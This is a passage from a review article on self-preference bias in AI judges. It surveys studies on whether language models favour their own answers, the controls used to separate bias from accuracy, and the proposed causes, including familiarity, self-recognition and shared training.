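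All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. When the models instead played the doctor in a conversation with a simulated patient, the average gap was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Measuring self-preference by plain win rate would have given very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so only part of that was self-preference. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above 18.8% of competing answers, yet placed it slightly higher than the other judges did.

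Scores could also hide self-preference. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, but ranked them more than two places higher. Its scores may have been low because it marked strictly. Checking only whether a judge gives itself high scores would have missed one of the strongest cases of self-preference in the group.

A weakness of the design is that the second opinion comes entirely from other models. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so GPT-5.6 Sol's answers may have had real merits that the other judges overlooked. Medical answers also differ from stories and essays, although the judges were comparing several responses to one request, as they would with two drafts of the same text.

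Because the study included two models from each developer, its averages also give a rough idea of how much of the preference is specific to the judge's own model. Ansari and colleagues found that, on average, judges ranked answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. That average covers both a judge's own answers and those of its sibling, the developer's other model. Combined with the 1.22 places for own answers, it implies that a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. The team cautions that its analysis cannot cleanly separate the two preferences, and the difference of about a quarter of a place could be uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the apparent self-preference in these judges extends to their sibling's answers, so having the sibling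 judge instead would remove very little of it.

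## How much of the measured self-preference is bias?

A model can vote for its own answer without being biased, either because the answer is better or because the model is a bad judge and often picks poor answers, whoever wrote them. If a strong model judged perfectly and a weak one chose at random, the strong model would vote for itself most of the time and the weak one would vote for its own bad answers half the time, but neither would be biased towards itself.

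Telling these cases apart requires an independent way to know which answer is better. A program can check answers to mathematics, coding and simple instruction-following tasks, so many of the best-controlled studies use them. There is much less evidence about prose.

### Answers that a program can check

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders. The answers were to 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and a set of short programming tasks. The team concentrated on pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so the correct verdict was clear.

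Models that did a task well tended to judge it well too. They also preferred their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. When Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest models, chose its own answer in these pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on factual questions and 85% in programming. (72B means the model has 72 billion adjustable values.) The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 97%, 89% and 81%.

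However, these percentages do not prove that the judges could recognise a correct answer. A model that is right in nearly all the pairs where only one answer is right will score highly by choosing its own answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B came close to doing that in mathematics. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on factual questions and 63% in programming. The mathematics figure is uncertain because the model made so few mistakes, but the larger models tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often than the smaller ones did.

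Chen and colleagues call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer. The error is harmful, but it may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A model that misunderstands a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and could be persuaded just as easily by another model's wrong solution.

### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to test that possibility. They begin with a formula for a judge's bias, which uses three quantities:

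- Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same average for the pairs in which its own answer is worse.

Over all pairs, the judge votes for itself with an average probability of Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. A perfect judge's average would be Acc. The bias is the difference between the two:

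bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first part is the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the credit it withholds from them when they are better.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs (Acc = 0.6). The judge votes for itself in 90% of those 60 pairs (LSP = 0.9) and in 40% of the other 40 (ILSP = 0.4). The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10, which is the difference between the 70% of pairs where the judge votes for itself and the 60% where it should.

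Because the bias is one part minus the other, a judge can have zero bias and still make many mistakes in its own favour. If the LSP in this example fell to about 0.73, the bias would disappear, but the judge would still vote for its own worse answers 40% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

A judge that picks at random has an ILSP of 0.5, so a high ILSP does not prove favouritism. As a control, the team took each question where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and looked for another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. The judge then compared that answer with the rival's. The question is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own.

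If the judge in the example votes for the other model's worse answer 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage points come from favouring its own text. It gave itself 16 undeserved votes in the 100 pairs, and it would have given 14 of them to equally poor answers from another model.

### What remained after the control

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs. Their paper gives two inconsistent accounts of the main result. According to the abstract, about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of all the self-preference. The introduction instead attributes 89.6% of the self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion accordingly puts the part that exceeds the control at 10.4%.

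The detailed results, which cover 54 combinations of a judge and a task, support the introduction's version. On a simple average, the judges voted for their own worse answers 39.5% of the time, only 2.9 percentage points above the control. The excess was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations and zero or negative in 21.

The next table groups these results by task. The excess is how much more often the judges voted for their own worse answers than for another model's.

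| Task | Votes for own worse answers | Excess over the control, in points | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 of 11 judges |
| Factual questions | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| General chatbot requests | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Translation from German | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
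| Truthfulness | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 (two judges, two collections) |

The smallest judge, Qwen2.5 0.5B, shows how incompetence can look like bias. On chatbot requests, it chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so it was practically guessing.

The overall average understates the problem for stronger judges, which people usually choose. On factual questions, the excess rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. It was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. So part of what Chen and colleagues found in strong models does seem to come from the models favouring their own answers.

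The control also works less well for writing than for mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, because two summaries can both be worse than a third while one is much better than the other. When the team repeated Panickssery and colleagues' experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 now appeared to be biased against their own work. But the alternatives to GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may well have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost to the same rival. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, after a small check against human judgements. These results therefore cast doubt on the original finding but do not show that the models are biased against their own work.

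For chatbot requests, translation and truthfulness, the answer key was the majority vote of three other models. This removes direct self-preference from the key, but the three models could share preferences that skilled readers lack. The results for mathematics and programming are more reliable because they do not depend on preference.

Some of the team's own checks are reassuring. Across judges and tasks, the judge succeeded about as often as the models that supplied the alternative answers. The judges were also about as uncertain when voting on another model's poor answer as on their own poor answer, as one would expect if the difficulty of the question caused much of the error.

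A popular remedy is to have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this made a judge less likely to choose its own wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 32B in mathematics, the rate fell from 71% to 56%. With the control in place, however, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. For Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning removed the excess on factual questions but doubled it in mathematics, from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

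### Rubrics and corrections

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its 12 judges decided whether an answer met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a test of its code, and a program supplied the correct verdict. The researchers measured how often each judge passed its own failing answers, then divided this by how often it passed failing answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

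For code, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges. For written instructions, it ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and was clearly above 1 for few judges.

This ratio corrects for a judge's general leniency, but it does not compare answers to the same question. GPT-5 judged code correctly 97% of the time, so its own failures probably fell on unusually hard tests, which it might also misjudge in another model's work. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but this problem may still account for much of the figure of 20. Their study has a finding more directly relevant to comparing drafts. On written instructions, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one at a time, although the team tested this only on open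 models.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) asked instead whether a model resists corrections to its own draft. They collected 85 drafts that each broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capitals or to include a certain word. For each draft, they found one small edit that a program confirmed would fix the mistake. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family also accepted or rejected it in a new conversation.

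The models rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections to their own drafts, while the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points, with a margin of error from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that models defend their own work. The comparison depends heavily on which outside models were used, because their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, while all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the corrections to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

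When a model rejected a valid correction to its own draft, it gave a flaw in the edit as its reason in 38 of 39 cases. One model complained that the edit had added the required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme, a reasonable objection that the checking program could not take into account. The test has little to do with style. The study did not test whether a model that accepts a correction to a missing capital letter might still resist a professional's revision of a sentence it rates highly. It also used only mid-tier models, because stronger ones make too few mistakes of this kind.

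### Judges that vote against themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found almost as many judges leaning against their own answers as towards them, which is evidence against self-preference being a general property of language models. They had 20 models answer 100 general chatbot requests, about a third of which asked for a piece of text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no other role in the study, scored every answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

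Each of the 20 models then judged pairs made up of its own answer and an equally good one. The team counted how often it chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they gave the same judge equally good pairs by two other models, named one answer in advance, and counted how often the judge chose that answer in both orders. The difference is their measure of self-preference. Six of the 20 judges show the range:

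| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Stronger judges were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, was the best at picking the better answer when the scores were far apart, but also the most biased towards its own answers.

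The baseline removes less than the team suggests. It averages over pairs by other models, so it mainly reflects how often the judge sticks to a choice when the order changes, and doesn't account for anything special about the judge's own answers. If LongCat wrote unusually long answers and most judges liked long answers, LongCat would choose its own more often than the baseline, but every other judge might favour LongCat's answers too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could likewise mean that most judges like the style of its answers less than the answers' scores suggest. Ruling this out would require the other judges to vote on the same pairs.

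Ansari and colleagues compared verdicts on the same answer and found self-preference in newer models judging medical answers. The self-preference persisted when the judges had no rubric. This comparison removes differences in answer quality, but something other than favouritism could still explain the result. A judge with a mistaken medical belief will agree with its own answer, and it might agree just as readily with another model's answer that contained the same mistake.

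Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four judges that had favoured themselves. Most of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it slightly.

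The paper's results for writing tasks alone are hard to use because its tables are inconsistent. For requests to produce a text, one table gives a self-preference of 86 points for a reasoning version of Qwen3, and another gives 33.6. The overall figures for the 20 judges are more reliable, but they combine writing tasks with requests for information and explanations.

### Descriptions of products, papers and films

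The most complete test on short prose uses data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five models write descriptions and then had the same models choose between these and human-written ones. For each kind of item, Żatuchin arranged the results in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Each cell shows the share of choices that went to the model's description. In the five diagonal cells, a model judged its own writing.

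His statistical model treats each cell as a sum:

share = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + judge's general leaning towards machine text + own-model premium (diagonal cells only) + chance variation

Suppose the overall average is 70%, GPT-4's text does 10 points better than average across all judges, and GPT-4 as a judge chooses machine text 5 points more often than average. We would then expect GPT-4 to choose its own text 70 + 10 + 5 = 85% of the time. If it does so 88% of the time, the extra 3 points are its own-model premium. Every writer and every judge appears exactly once on the diagonal, so the average premium is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the rest.

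For products, the premium was 0.788 − 0.775, or 0.013, so a judge was only 1.3 percentage points more likely to choose the machine's description when its own model had written it. The premium was −0.010 for research abstracts and 0.054 for films. Across all three, it was 0.019, with a margin of error from −0.008 to 0.046. A model chose its own text more often than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases.

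To check whether chance could explain the result, Żatuchin reassigned the "own" judge for each writer in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the combined premium was at least as large as the real one, so the real pairing was not unusual. The test would have had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point premium and an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point one. A large premium in these data is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

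Position bias could have produced a misleading result for one judge. Llama 3.1 70B seemed biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them 19.5 points less often than the other models' descriptions. But it decided 72% of the pairs involving its own text by position alone, compared with 26% of the other pairs. Among the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points.

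Żatuchin's method does find a premium in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one passage retrieved from a collection and one that a model had written. Models relied more on passages they had written, with a premium of 14.8 points. But a model's own passage also repeats claims the model would already make, so this result may reflect agreement about facts rather than a preference for its own prose.

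All five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer judges in the medical study may behave differently. Żatuchin also runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that his business has an interest in whether models share one taste. The counts behind his figures are public, so others can check them.

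The judges in the experiment also never had to choose between their own text and another model's. Every judge strongly favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, which left little room for GPT-4 to prefer them even more. If Claude has to choose between its own draft and one by GPT, both drafts have the general appeal of machine prose, so a small preference for one model's style could matter more.

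### Choosing the ingredients of a story

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested models' creative choices rather than their prose. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 it would find most useful for a story. The ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had chosen each set.

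After adjusting for how good each model's sets were and how strictly each judge marked, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every set the same few scores. The simple averages show larger gaps for some judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points. But nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's sets high scores, so Kimi's gap may partly reflect the quality of its sets.

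A separate analysis of all ten judges, which allowed each its own degree of self-preference, also found no significant effect on average, so that finding does not depend on leaving out two judges after seeing their scores. The judges varied considerably, however, and an average near zero can include some that favour their own sets and others that mark them down, much as Yang and colleagues found with chatbot answers.

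A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing, so the selections contained patterns a judge could recognise. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so the selections didn't include each model's own wording. If self-preference depends on phrasing and rhythm, this test would miss it.

Nobody has yet applied the control used by Roytburg and colleagues to full stories or essays. Skilled readers would have to find pairs in which the judge's own draft is the weaker one, then match that draft with another model's draft of about the same quality. The control would be especially useful for stories and essays because many models agree with experts barely more often than chance when two texts are close in quality. Such a judge will often pick its own weaker draft even if it has no preference for its own writing.

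## Why would a model favour text like its own?

A judge normally reads its own text without being told who wrote it, so any extra favour must come from the text and how the judge responds to it. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about a tenth of measured self-preference exceeded their control, but the excess was larger in some strong judges. Many judges also prefer machine prose in general. A good explanation would account for both preferences, and the simplest candidate starts from how models write.

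### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model writes by choosing likely words, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If the proposal is right, a judge will tend to favour its own text even if it cannot tell who wrote it. It will also tend to favour text by similar models, to the extent that they use similar phrasing.

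The team used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Eight of the models that wrote the answers acted as judges. To measure self-preference, the team compared how often a judge agreed with votes for its own answer and with votes for the rival's. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answer and 42.5% of the votes for the rival's. This gap of 52 points was the largest of the eight, but it may exaggerate the bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the few votes against it may include many close calls, where an unbiased judge would often disagree with the voter too.

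To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the judge's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, for answers A and B in each pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and, within each group, compared how often the judge chose A with how often the voters did. Suppose that when A is much more predictable than B, people choose A 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time. The extra 20 points would suggest that the judge favours predictable text more than people do. Four of the six judges they could test this way showed such an excess.

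They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same difference in perplexity, those four judges gave similar results whether or not they had written one of the answers.

The main gap in this evidence is that the team could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. Newer Llama models' judgements also tracked perplexity more closely than people's did, but the collection contained none of those models' own answers, so their self-preference could not be measured. The results are also correlations. Predictable answers may be clearer or more conventionally organised, and the judges may have been responding to that. GPT models' high ratings for Heilig's nonsense also count against the explanation.

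Later work confirms that a model's own text is unusually predictable to it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word before it sees it, and found that each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models of about 2B parameters and largest at about 70B, where the reduction was equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer next words. However, the five models read the answers as if they were their own turns in a conversation, while a judge usually reads them as material supplied by the user.

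Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears when texts are about equally predictable. For each of nine open judges, they looked at the quarter of texts that the judge found most predictable. In that quarter, their self-preference ratio (1 means none) was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for written instructions. The judges therefore showed little or no self-preference for the two kinds of prose. Predictability may not fully explain the self-preference for code, although a judge's own programs could still have been the most predictable ones within that quarter.

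### Can a model recognise its own text?

Panickssery and colleagues' experiments with news summaries suggested instead that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Results from later studies conflict on whether models can recognise their own text.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Their test was based on the security questions a bank might use to identify a customer. Each model wrote questions meant to help it identify its own answers later, such as a request to invent an entity and describe three of its powers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. The team removed any answers that named a model or its developer, and each model then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

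When Davidson and colleagues asked language models which answer they had written, the models seemed to choose the one they thought best. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weaker models generally attributed the stronger models' answers to themselves. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. On a few questions, a model did identify its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because of a distinctive opening, refusal or format.

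A judge may identify a text as its own because it rates the text highly. If so, a correlation between recognition and preference is weak evidence that recognition causes the preference. Pombal and colleagues found that their self-preference ratio for code was 1.88 when the judge identified its answer as its own and 0.72 when it did not. That fits the idea that recognition causes preference, but a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more likely both to pass it and to identify it as its own.

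*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models were poor at recognising their own writing, using newer models and a set of texts that included stories and opinion essays. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a tenth of the texts, then said whether they had written each one. On average, they were right 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500, while always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

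When the models guessed who had written the longer texts, 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined often linked good writing with these well-known families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released. A model can therefore fail this test because it has little information about itself, even if its own phrasing still influences its preferences.

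Studies disagree about whether models can recognise their own text, and much of the disagreement comes from how they test it. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions. The models did better when they compared two texts, as in Panickssery and colleagues' main test, than when they saw one at a time, as in Bai and colleagues' test. They also did better when the other author was a weaker model. Differences in the models' ratings on the Arena leaderboard explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each judge's accuracy.

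Quality was only part of the explanation, though. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how often each model would recognise its own text against a rival with the same rating. In direct comparisons, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and clearly above it for 17. The advantage could be small, with estimates of 53% for GPT-4.1 and 56% for GPT-4o. It also doesn't prove that the models recognised their own writing, because a judge that favoured its own style and claimed to have written whichever text it preferred would also score above 50%.

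The team also trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, to identify text by Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B as its own. After the training, it ranked Qwen's answers to general requests 1.14 places higher. Training the Qwen model to identify text by a larger OpenAI model as its own raised its ranking of the OpenAI model's answers by 0.33 places. Learning to identify text as its own can therefore make a judge favour that text, although this training, like Panickssery and colleagues', may simply have taught the judge to select it.

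The newest model in these recognition tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and St. Amand and colleagues did not test creative writing. The results may therefore not apply to how well the models of late 2026 recognise their own stories.

A model may also contain information about authorship that does not show up in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. A simple classifier could use these activations to separate model-written news summaries from human ones, even very short ones. This is evidence of a difference between machine and human text, but it does not show that a model can tell its own text from another model's or that the difference affects its verdicts.

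*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could recognise its own writing by comparing a text with internal traces of what it had intended to write. This might help within a single conversation, but a judge that reads a draft in a new conversation has no such traces.

### What happens when the style changes

If judges favour their own text because of its style, giving both texts the same style should reduce self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested this on general chatbot requests. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than a panel of other models chose that answer. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. In the examples below, each judge compared its own answers with those of the other model from its family.

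| Judge | New style | Self-preference before, in points | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The percentages make some of these changes look larger than they are. With 500 requests, the reduction for Qwen2.5 72B amounts to about four verdicts. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because its initial bias was large. Rewriting also replaced both models' wording with DeepSeek's, which would have made a judge's own answer less predictable to it. The experiment therefore cannot separate a preference for a style from a preference for predictable text.

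Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller changes. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions and gave a short reason for each answer. The team focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other answer was right. In these pairs, judges were more likely to favour their own answer if they identified it as theirs. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

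The disguise reduced the effect a little, but most of it remained. Kimi K2 chose its own wrong answer 68% of the time, down from 71%, and Mistral Small 24B did so 66% of the time, down from 73%. Across the four judges with exact figures, the rate fell by three to seven points, while their ability to identify their own answers fell by only one to three points.

Lower quality is unlikely to explain the change. Thirty people compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality, and judges reacted less to the same alterations when the answer was not their own. These results are consistent with judges recognising their own text, but also with judges favouring familiar text, because a synonym chosen by another model usually makes an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it.

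Mahbub and Feng then tried the opposite. They had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen if familiar wording were the only cause. They think that with the difference in style gone, each judge chose the answer it agreed with. When they combined the rival's correct choice with a reason written by the judge, the three larger judges became more likely to accept it, which suggests that wording and agreement both matter.

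When a model favours its own fiction, the wording is a more likely cause than agreement with its own choice of ending or theme. Chae and colleagues had models judge selections of story ingredients that contained none of the models' own wording, and found no reliable self-preference on average. However, choosing ingredients is a much simpler task than developing them into a story.

### Training on a relative's text

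A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after this effect. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They used each set of answers to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B, which had no previous chat training, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three original models then judged how these copies, called "students", answered new requests.

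The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same students. Suppose GPT-4o chooses its own student's answers 62% of the time and Gemini chooses them 38% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 24% above that average (12 / 50). The score is the mean of this excess and the same calculation for Gemini and its student. Because both judges see the same answers, a difference in quality between the students cannot by itself produce a positive score.

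The score was 23.6% for the Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training text.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant sibling | 2.8% |

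Leakage scores were close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama with both kinds of student, but ranged from 16% to 28% for the two pairs of judges that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may already have had similar preferences, in which case neither would favour its own student much over the other's.

Recognition is an unlikely cause, because the three judges identified their own students' text only about as often as chance, or less. The students' writing was distinctive, since a small program trained to tell the three apart identified the writer of an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini students and from 18.8% to 14.6% for the Llama and Gemini students. Changing only the wording had less effect. Leakage was greater for subjective requests, including writing, than for mathematics.

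Developers often train models on other models' text and rarely publish the details, so two models with different names and owners may be more closely related than users can know.

Training two models on the same data can also make them less likely to favour their own text over each other's. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, their self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own chat versions, which had learned from different data. But two models that learn the same writing habits may also both prefer that kind of prose to a person's.

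### Learning taste from human ratings

A model may also favour text like its own because of the human ratings that developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. People compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they choose. Many of these raters are not writers or editors, and they may favour prose that is smooth, tidy and easy to follow. The model would then learn to write such prose, and may apply the same standard when it judges other text.

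If the people who rate outputs for different companies have similar tastes, those companies' models would acquire similar tastes too. That would explain why model judges prefer text written by many different models, and why they often agree with lay readers over experts, even if no judge can recognise its own text. If this explanation is right, judges should strongly prefer model-written text but favour their own only slightly more than other models'.

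This argument fits the results for very short stories, where models agreed with lay readers, better than the results for product descriptions, where they did not. Training may exaggerate the raters' taste, or teach the model preferences that the raters never had.

A model may write and judge by the same standard, even when readers reject that standard. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that advanced models may judge answers by how well they follow the policies the models learned in training. GPT-4 may have learned both to add such caveats and to reward them.

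Comparing models before and after chat training gives more direct evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues found self-preference in models that had only learned to predict text, so a model can favour its own answers without having been trained on human ratings. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference was 25.6 points before chat training and 0.2 points after. However, a model without chat training is often a poor judge, which could account for some of the 25.6 points. The comparison was also between two models' answers, whereas the argument about ratings mainly concerns machine prose and human prose.

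Li and colleagues tested whether a student model could pick up a judge's preferences from ratings alone. The leakage score was 5.2% when the student learned from the judge's choices between answers and 23.6% when it learned from the judge's own text. Ratings can pass on a preference, but in this experiment learning from the judge's text did so much more strongly. The ratings came from models, so the result only indirectly supports the claim about human raters.

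A direct test would train one copy of a model on general readers' choices and another copy on editors' choices. Each copy would then write new passages and judge passages written by both copies and by people. If the argument is right, the copies should disagree about which prose is best, each favouring the kind its raters liked, whoever wrote it.

### Telling the causes apart

These causes can reinforce one another. Similar training data and ratings give models similar habits, so a model's text is fairly predictable to other models and most predictable to the model itself. A judge may then identify the text it likes as its own. Shared habits would produce a general preference for machine prose, and only habits peculiar to one model could make it favour its own text over other models' text. This fits the small own-text preference that Żatuchin found in short descriptions. Recognition has the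 weakest support as a cause in blind judgement, because most of the evidence for it could also come from judges identifying text they already like as their own.

To separate familiarity from recognition, an experiment must vary predictability and authorship independently. Skilled readers would select pairs of passages they consider equally good, one by the judge and one by another model. In pairs where the judge finds the other model's passage more predictable, it would choose that passage if it favours familiar text, and its own if it favours text it recognises as its own.

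| The judge's own passage is | If only predictability matters | If only recognition matters |
|---|---|---|
| As predictable as the other | No preference | Its own, if it recognises it |
| Less predictable than the other | The other model's | Its own, if it recognises it |

The second kind of pair is hard to find. Pombal and colleagues' judges had written so few of the texts they found unpredictable that the estimates for those texts were unreliable. Researchers could create more by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This can also make the writing worse, so the skilled readers would have to check each passage again. Researchers would then ask the judge, in a separate conversation, to identify the passage it had written. If the judge did not favour the passages it correctly identified more than equally predictable passages by the other model,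 recognition would be an unlikely cause.

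## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text?

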